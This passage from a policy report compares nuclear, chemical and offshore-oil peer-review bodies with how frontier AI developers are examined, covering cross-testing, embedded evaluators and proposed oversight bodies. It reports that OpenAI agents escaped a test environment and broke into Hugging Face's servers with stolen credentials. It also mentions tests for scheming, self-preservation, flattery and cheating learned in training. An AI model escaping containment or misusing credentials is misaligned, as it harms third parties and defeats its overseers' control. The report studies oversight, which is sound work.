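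The commission thought an INPO for oil could work because the companies shared a reputation and could easily afford it. They also needed the government's permission to drill. The oil under federal waters belongs to the public, so the government could make membership of a safety institute a condition of access.

The commission expected the differences between the oil and nuclear industries to cause trouble. Oil companies range from global giants to small independents, keep moving to new places, and use many technologies. Rex Tillerson, then the head of ExxonMobil, told the commission that "safety is not proprietary", but Michael Bromwich, the government's chief offshore regulator, warned that companies might resist inspections that could expose their technical secrets. The commission proposed starting with the riskiest wells, combining the institute's own staff with experts on loan, and having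 companies report their audit scores to their directors and insurers.

The commission was firmest about keeping the institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote the industry's safety standards and also lobbied for it. Industry representatives told the commission that API's proposed standards were increasingly set at a "lowest common denominator" that almost any operator could meet. The Interior Department had adopted many API standards as regulations, so weak standards weakened federal regulation. API had also resisted a rule that would have required every offshore operator to adopt a full safety management system.

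API replied on 11 January 2011, the day the commission reported. In *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011), its upstream director, Erik Milito, accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident". After Three Mile Island, the utilities had acted on the assumption that one incident would cast doubt on their entire industry. The commission had also looked beyond one incident. It reported that operators had lost control of wells in the US part of the Gulf 79 times between 1996 and 2009. It also found that from 2004 to 2009 the rate of offshore deaths per hour worked was more than four times higher in US than in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both.

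### The Center for Offshore Safety

The oil industry formed the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. ISHN's *Petroleum industry to create center for offshore safety* reported that API cited INPO and Responsible Care among the centre's models, and that API's separately funded standards and certification arm would run it. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) instead endorsed a centre that would train and license workers, with leaders from neutral organisations outside the petroleum industry.

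The centre writes guidance, collects safety data from members and accredits the firms that audit operators' safety management systems. The government now requires these audits, but commercial firms do them, not staff from other operators. There were five such firms when *Safety first, safety always* (Winter, 2022) described the system for API. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) found that operators must correct the deficiencies that auditors report but need not look for the root causes. Contractors do at least 80 percent of the offshore work, and the regulator cannot apply the rule to them directly.

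Membership is voluntary. For its first few years the centre admitted only deepwater operators as full members, but in early 2015 it opened to every company working in US offshore waters. By May 2016 it had 14 operators, 6 drilling contractors and 10 service or equipment companies, according to the National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*, which suggested that the annual cost kept others out. The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) counted about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors in the Gulf at the time, so fewer than one operator in five had joined.

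The centre later cut its fee to a nominal sum, and smaller companies began to join. Because the largest companies belong, its coverage is much higher when measured by volume. Members accounted for 60 to 67 percent of offshore production in the National Academies' 2023 figures. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on the industry, reported that they accounted for 78 percent of activity in 2024, measured by hours worked. But the blog also found that Cox, the company with by far the most violations that year, was not a member. Neither was Transocean, which had run the Deepwater Horizon, and only two drilling contractors still belonged.

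Members of the presidential commission continued to monitor offshore safety after it closed. Their first report card, Oil Spill Commission Action's *Assessing Progress* (2012), said that the centre had started slowly and should become completely independent of API. It gave the industry's safety efforts a C+, according to Scientific American. Four years later, the National Academies also recommended independence and said that every company working offshore should be required to join.

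Neither had happened by 2023. In a report that year, the National Academies saw some advantages in the arrangement, since the centre is part of API's technical side, saves on administration and makes its guidance available to non-members. But they found that top executives did not gather there to lead or press one another, as they do in nuclear power. This finding is unlikely to reflect an outsider's prejudice, because the committee included a former head of the centre who still consulted for it, a conflict of interest that the National Academies disclosed.

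The committee blamed the lack of cooperation partly on fear of lawsuits, which has slowed the sharing of information but not prevented it. By July 2022 companies representing 92 percent of offshore production were giving incident data to SafeOCS, a neutral programme funded by the regulator, though workers rarely reported to it. Companies cooperated more readily on equipment, which did not require anyone to criticise a competitor, and spent billions of dollars on systems to cap a runaway well.

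The committee judged that offshore safety management has improved considerably since 2010. It credited compulsory safety management systems, stricter well-control rules, better data and training, and inspections that focus on the greatest risks. It also found too little data to show a trend in the risk of a catastrophe, so the centre's own contribution is unknown.

### What separates strong copies from weak ones

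| | Members | Separate from the lobby group | Who checks members | Regulator or insurer behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Every US operator | Yes | Peers and INPO staff | NRC and NEIL |
| JANTI, 2005–2012 | Every Japanese operator | Yes | Peers and JANTI staff | A regulator inside the industry ministry |
| JANSI, since 2012 | Every Japanese operator | Yes | Peers and JANSI staff | An independent regulator |
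| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members of the trade association | No | Mostly the members themselves | None that required membership |
| Responsible Care since certification | Members of the trade association | No | Outside auditors | None that required membership |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Companies that choose to join | No | Outside auditors | A regulator that requires audits but not membership |

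Full membership matters because companies join voluntary bodies, or stay out of them, for their own reasons. Dirtier chemical firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, perhaps because they needed to improve their reputations, while some of the oil companies with the worst records stayed out of the Center for Offshore Safety. Mandatory membership avoids both problems.

There is less direct evidence that **independence from lobbying** matters. API's record shows how an advocate can weaken safety standards, but both bodies housed within lobby groups were also voluntary and had no peer visits, so it is unclear which of the three weaknesses did the most damage.

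**A regulator or insurer behind the body** is the best-supported factor, and some of the evidence comes from the electricity industry itself. US utilities opposed federal rules on coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, and the government stepped back in favour of their voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. It belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear plants and is a member of INPO, so the same company was under a demanding system for nuclear power and a weak one for coal ash.

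**Visits by peers** have the weakest support of the four. Neither Responsible Care nor the oil industry's centre relied on them, which may partly explain why both had disappointing results. Japan had peer visits, but they did not prevent the Fukushima accident.

The table's six rows are too few to show which features are essential, especially since three describe nuclear power and two describe the same chemical programme. Only the chemical industry has statistical studies comparing members with non-members, and their results differ depending on whether they measure pollution or accidents. The failures are more informative than the successes because they show that an industry can adopt INPO's language, and even name INPO as a model, while leaving out the arrangements that would oblige its worst performers to take part.

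## How frontier AI developers examine one another today

Frontier developers have an industry association, but it resembles the oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety more than INPO. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. In the autumn of 2026, they agreed to let outside researchers work in their offices. But by early December 2026, no developer had announced a peer review, in which a team including practitioners from other developers would examine how the company operates.

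### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is an industry-funded non-profit whose tasks are to identify good practice, support research, and help companies share information with one another and with governments, universities and civil society. According to Thomas, every major developer except xAI belonged in April 2026. His count leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are not among those six companies either. The Forum has no power over companies that do not join.

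In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to warn one another about dangers specific to frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* list three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and tampering with training data;
- threats, such as likely attackers and the methods they use;
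- "capabilities of concern", which could cause harm on a large scale, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The nearest nuclear counterpart is INPO's programme for sharing operating experience. A developer that discovers a new jailbreak can warn the others before criminals try it on their models. Unlike INPO's members, the Forum's members can choose what they share, and no visiting team checks how the others respond. The categories also concern models and attackers, so they leave out most management failures, such as the weakness in Anthropic's own monitoring that the false tip in Philadelphia exposed.

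In June testimony, Meserole (2026), executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, described its information-sharing arrangement as a private channel that runs alongside the Forum's public website. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many warnings members exchange or whether any has prevented harm. In May the Forum (2026) called for clearer rules and protections for companies that share information.

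The Forum also publishes guidance on the thresholds at which a developer should take extra precautions, the reporting of biological safety tests, and ways to assess whether a model has a dangerous capability. These papers could become part of a common standard for reviewers, but INPO's performance objectives are broader and include supervision and the conduct of the head office.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

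In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that rival developers had never done this before. Both companies temporarily eased some external safeguards, which let the testers see more of how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

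OpenAI tested which instructions the Claude models followed when instructions conflicted, and whether they resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed against the people they worked for. The models generally handled conflicting instructions well, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. They often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, up to 70 percent of the time by OpenAI's measure. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini answered more of the questions and got more of them wrong.

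Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help people do harm, and abilities that could undermine safety testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more worrying because they often cooperated with simulated requests for help with crimes such as making drugs or biological weapons. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. VentureBeat reported that both companies found the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, more resistant to jailbreaks than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

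Each company gained from tests it had not designed, since developers tend to test for failures they already expect. But the exchange was like two utilities testing each other's pumps without visiting the plants, because neither company saw how the other trained its models, how its staff used unreleased models, or how its managers decided a model was ready for release.

The companies published their findings in late August, after OpenAI had released GPT-5. They said the results would help businesses choose between models, so each was in effect reviewing a competitor's product in front of its customers. This gives each company a commercial reason to find fault, but also a reason to be polite, because its own models are being tested at the same time. INPO avoids both problems by keeping its reports private.

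The exercise also took place during a dispute. Earlier that August, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. The companies do not appear to have repeated the tests in 2026.

### From testing models to assessing companies

Outside organisations have also mostly tested models. Since GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has let them examine early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version just before release misses some of the worst dangers. Developers use their models internally long before releasing them, and safety depends partly on a developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use.

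In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive or resist their developers, argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development.

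A few months before the incident, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, carried out a broader assessment, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out as they work, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then a public one that included only the private details the companies had approved. It assessed whole companies instead of particular models and designed the exercise to be repeated. This is the closest developers have come to a WANO review, but METR did the work instead of a team from other developers.

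### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and promised that Anthropic would do so. He compared this to government supervisors working inside banks. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not. Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

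On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, an independent evaluator, had begun work. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six team members office space and company equipment. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

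These terms are a clear improvement for METR. Anthropic had been allowed to review and edit the summary of the Claude Mythos 5.1 tests that METR (2026) published on 1 September. For those tests, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten working days to try the model itself.

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. One, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal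 data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. The work took about 28 person-weeks. A full INPO team spends 36 to 50 person-weeks at a plant, but it has to cover everything from maintenance to leadership, while METR's team had one main question.

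The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined Anthropic's own account of the dangers. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR probably would not have published this if it were merely trying to please Anthropic.

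The main report's weak point is its evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR could still share its overall conclusions freely, tell readers about the redactions, and say which conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". When a committee of the British Parliament asked about them, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

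Anthropic's explanation for the redactions also shows why real peer review would be difficult. If competitors could use the redacted evidence to catch up, Anthropic could not safely show it to a review team that included their engineers. Reviewers might not need data on how fast research is moving to judge whether managers listen to warnings, but they would need the redacted evidence to answer many other safety questions.

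Gyges argued in September, before METR published these reports, that METR lacked independence, staff and authority. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. These ties would be a serious objection to a financial auditor, but they matter less in a comparison with nuclear power, where the reviewers come from the industry and often know their hosts. The objection about authority is stronger. A utility that left INPO might lose its insurance or face a regulator's questions, but Anthropic invited METR in and can end the arrangement without either consequence.

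### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-like access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of several of the agreements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Planned scale | Who gets the findings |
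|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI, and the public through two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working with OpenAI's own | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some published lessons |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and probably its monitoring later | Two assessments | OpenAI and the public |
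| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI and the public |

Reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, can also teach it to cheat. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed run and examine versions of the model from different points in training.

OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information from their reports, but Apollo's terms say that it cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the assessors may also explain publicly what conditions limited their work. This matters because readers cannot judge a favourable report without knowing what the assessors were unable to see.

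Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays no fee. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, which are the ones Apollo thought outside testers most needed to examine.

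Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee at least cannot say that executives withheld unwelcome ones. Transluce can also complain to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI's staff about access or redactions. INPO took a similar route at Peach Bottom, though it had the backing of a regulator's shutdown order.

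NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism of OpenAI's restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

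OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving them access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz thought the assessors were well chosen and the programme was worth having, but that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce agreed that it fell short, saying that its own access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but has not finalised the details with OpenAI.

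The limits on conversation would hinder a peer reviewer more than the redactions would. WANO's reviewers rely on watching and questioning a plant's staff, and the counterpart who checks their notes doesn't decide in advance whom they may talk to.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A month before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details of what they had shared.

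The researchers said OpenAI had put its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak wrote that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

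The public evidence does not show who is right. An employee whose job is to talk to an outside assessor can still share something that a reasonable policy forbids, and a company can use such a policy to punish employees for being inconveniently candid. Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI could help settle the matter by saying which rule each researcher broke, and it might be able to do so without revealing the information they shared.

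Three employees have lost their jobs, and at least one believes it was for the way he spoke to an assessor. Whoever is right, other employees may decide to tell assessors as little as possible. Keeping a review from the public would not reassure them, because they would be afraid of their own employer. The list of approved employees in the November agreements makes the rules clearer for the people on it, but everyone else now has a reason to stay silent.

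### How close these practices come to peer review

| Practice | Do people from other developers take part? | What do they examine? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Yes | Warnings that members choose to send | Information sharing |
| The tests by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 | Yes | Released models | Model testing |
| METR's assessment of several developers in 2026 | No | Internal models, and how companies use and monitor AI | Third-party assessment |
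| METR at Anthropic | No | How AI speeds up research, and the company's own risk report | Third-party assessment |
| Apollo Research, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | No | Training, safety tests and some internal use of models | Third-party assessment |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No | What happens inside models during training | Third-party assessment, close to contract work |

None of these practices is a peer review of an organisation. Some bring outsiders into the company, but those outsiders do not come from other developers, which take part only in the practices that stay outside it.

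Goodfire is the hardest to classify. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An assessor has a conflict of interest if the company it assesses may want to buy it, even if it has already turned that company down.

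Outside assessors have advantages over peers. They have no competing product to sell, so a developer can show them more, and they publish findings that INPO would keep secret. But few of them have the experience expected of a peer, such as running a frontier company's training programme or deciding whether to delay a release.

Anthropic's next evaluator may be a partial exception. In October the company said it was in early discussions with Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other people's models but also trains smaller ones of its own. Hugging Face's staff have some experience building models, and Anthropic would have less to fear from them than from OpenAI's staff. Hugging Face was also the victim of the July break-in, so it has more reason than most to ask how a developer keeps its agents under control.

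## Proposals for a peer-review body among AI developers

Most proposals for outside scrutiny of frontier developers assign it to auditors, an insurer or a national standards body. Few include INPO's central practice of having one company's staff examine another's work. The proposals also differ over who must take part and what happens to a developer that does badly.

### Consortia and outside reviewers

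*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines voluntary safety programmes in aviation and nuclear power, draws four lessons from each, and makes five recommendations to industry consortia and two to national regulators. The consortia include the Frontier Model Forum and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the US government convened. Simpson and colleagues argue that voluntary initiatives can apply companies' own expertise and money to new risks without burdening the companies too heavily. The nuclear example supports this only in part, because a utility would have to answer to its insurer for leaving INPO, but no one would hold an AI company to account for leaving the Forum.

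Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that developers hire outside firms to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. These documents explain how a developer will limit catastrophic risks, and twelve companies had published one by May 2025. The reviewer could be one of the four largest accounting firms, perhaps working with an evaluator such as METR. Reviews are voluntary, and the developer pays for them and decides their scope. In the lightest version, reviewers read documents about how the company is supposed to govern itself, and the company only has to announce that a review took place. In the most thorough version, reviewers also interview staff and inspect technical systems every 12 months. The company publishes a summary and does not take certain actions until it complies in key areas.

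A developer with an undemanding framework would easily pass such a review. Homewood and colleagues treat the quality of the framework as a separate question. A company can also drop a promise it finds hard to keep, as Anthropic did with its safety guarantee for new models.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors judge companies against industry best practice as well as their own policies. Auditors would look at the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security against theft and the way its managers make safety decisions. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels, showing readers how far to trust it. The best current practice reaches level 1, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more of the company's private information.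 At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can do that yet.

The developer's board and executives would receive the full report, regulators would sometimes see it, and the public would get a summary. Brundage and colleagues hope that government purchasing rules will push developers to take part. They leave open who should pay, and call for an arrangement that makes auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could expect more work under the plan, though they also have the most experience of the difficulties involved.

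### A compulsory mutual insurer

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, wants a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. One specialised insurer would cover all of these developers. Ideally, they would own it as a mutual, as US nuclear plant owners own NEIL. The law would bar developers from using a pure captive, an insurer that a company sets up to cover only itself.

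Developers would pay through their premiums. The insurer could charge a careless developer more, monitor its conduct, insist on particular precautions, or refuse to cover it. Trout acknowledges that insured companies have less reason to be careful, so the scheme would reduce harm only if the insurer's pressure outweighed that effect. Critics of this kind of regulation also cite insurers that set premiums too low to win customers, but a sole insurer would have no competitors to undercut. Trout's employer did not fund his article and would not obviously gain business from a mutual insurer owned by the developers.

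A mutual could also restore the incentive that competition weakens. In the earlier example of five firms, each rival won $3 billion in customers after an accident, and the precaution was worth only $140 million to the industry, less than its $150 million cost. Suppose the accident also did $20 billion of damage to outsiders, and the mutual had to pay for it. Five equal members would each lose another $4 billion, and the precaution would be worth $340 million to them together, which would give them good reason to check on one another. This works only if the law holds developers liable for the damage and the mutual can raise the money, which is harder with five members than with some 20 nuclear companies.

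### The US plans of 2026

In June 2026 the US government began to intervene in the release of particular models before it had a settled procedure. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to their models. The order allowed 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The same month, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models to keep foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

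On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the US brokers' regulator. The AI industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models.

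Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and for signs of deception. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers could not tailor their models to them. Once the method had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before anyone could release it in the United States, whatever country it came from. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger justified it. Thomas had proposed a similar organisation in April, but with compulsory membership from the start.

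The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the plan. However, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, while OpenAI's Sam Altman favoured a US-led international forum.

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one. Under this plan, a new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set its standards. It was unclear how the regulator would test models or who would fund it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave a different account in September, writing in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that the body would report to a Treasury official. He also thought the choice of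 agency mattered less than it once had, because a Supreme Court decision in June had left the President in control of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve.

The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization, but work on it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Officials did finish the framework for voluntary reviews by 1 August, as the June order required. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials would not say whether they would publish it. A few days later, they discussed it with the largest companies at the White House, and smaller developers were unhappy that the rules stayed private, according to Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

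In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) mentions a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Senator John Thune wanted an office that could block a model's release, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause until a new cabinet agency was ready.

On 29 September the administration settled, for now, on a voluntary agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Staff monitor the models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses both, and an independent board committee makes sure that problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and a peer-review body could grow out of those meetings. The accord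 creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

| Proposal | Who reviews | Who must take part | Who pays | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | An outside firm | Nobody | The developer | The developer may delay some actions |
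| Frontier AI auditing | Independent accredited auditors | Nobody at first, though government buyers could require it | Unsettled, but the developer by default | The board and executives get the full report, and the public gets a summary |
| Mutual insurer | The insurer | A few major developers, by law | Developers, through premiums | Higher premiums, new conditions or loss of cover |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first, later anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Mostly the industry | Nothing binding at first, later no US release |

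### How FINRA differs from INPO

Industry pays for both FINRA and INPO, but they do different jobs. US law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA. FINRA writes binding rules, most of which the SEC must approve, and its examiners check whether firms obey them. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and it publishes the penalties. INPO's reviewers, many of them on loan from other operators, report confidentially and can criticise an operator that has broken no rule.

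A binding rule has to be clear enough for an examiner to prove that a firm broke it. A ban on releasing any model that fails a certain test is clear enough, but a rule against the problem INPO found at Peach Bottom, where supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, would not be. Staff also have reason to be guarded with an examiner who can fine their employer. The nuclear industry separates INPO's peer review from the NRC's enforcement, and Hassabis's body would do part of the NRC's job. It would mainly test models and would only encourage good practice in matters such as security and the vetting of key staff, so a developer could pass its tests while its managers ignored warnings.

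Binding powers also raise a constitutional problem, because US courts let private organisations exercise federal power only under a government agency's supervision. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would need an agency able to review its decisions quickly. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting AI's risks or judging developers' safeguards, according to the abstract of his paper in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). If he is right, the agency might approve decisions it could not assess. INPO avoids the constitutional problem because it has no binding powers.

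### Objections and replies

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote that a body like FINRA could be reasonable but that its design had several unsolved problems. Nguyen was previously the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the US standards agency. The three compared industry funding to the way companies paid agencies to rate their own debt before the 2008 financial crisis. They proposed that AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, but not for the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.

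The history of accounting standards suggests that industry money and independent judgement can coexist. Gadinis describes how, in 1973, the profession's own bodies set up an international committee to write standards. In 2001 it became a board whose full-time members left their firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. But the change took 28 years, and it came only after the SEC had refused to recognise the committee's rules.

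The three also pointed out that outside testers now see only what each developer chooses to show them. Once review became compulsory, Hassabis's plan would solve this for models that developers want to sell. It might not cover models that a developer uses only internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. There is also no settled science of testing. Benchmarks become less useful over time, and a certificate is weak evidence about a system that has changed since it was issued. Quarterly updates would help keep benchmarks useful but would not establish what a good score proves. Peer review depends less on a science of testing, because practitioners can judge whether a company handles alerts competently without a benchmark.

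Their last objection relevant to peer review is security. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and some of its findings would themselves need to be kept secret. Reviewers who looked only at management would hold information that is less dangerous if stolen.

Graham Steele (2026) makes a broader objection in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank. He argues that self-regulatory organizations can be one part of AI regulation but never all of it, and warns against rules that favour a few established companies at the public's expense. The objection applies most strongly to the White House accord, which has no regulator behind it. Hassabis's plan gives federal agencies a role in testing and would eventually require models to pass before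 release. It also exempts weaker models, but a startup whose model crossed the threshold would face the same process as Google with a much smaller legal staff.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) defends private standards as the best "second-best" approach when ideal governance is out of reach. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares private standards with a perfect regulator. But the defense applies to voluntary standards that emerge from an open process with many participants, not to standards set by a handful of developers meeting in private.

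### An imagined visit to one developer

This illustration applies INPO's method to a fictional company, Developer A. Its four rivals, B to E, belong to the same review body.

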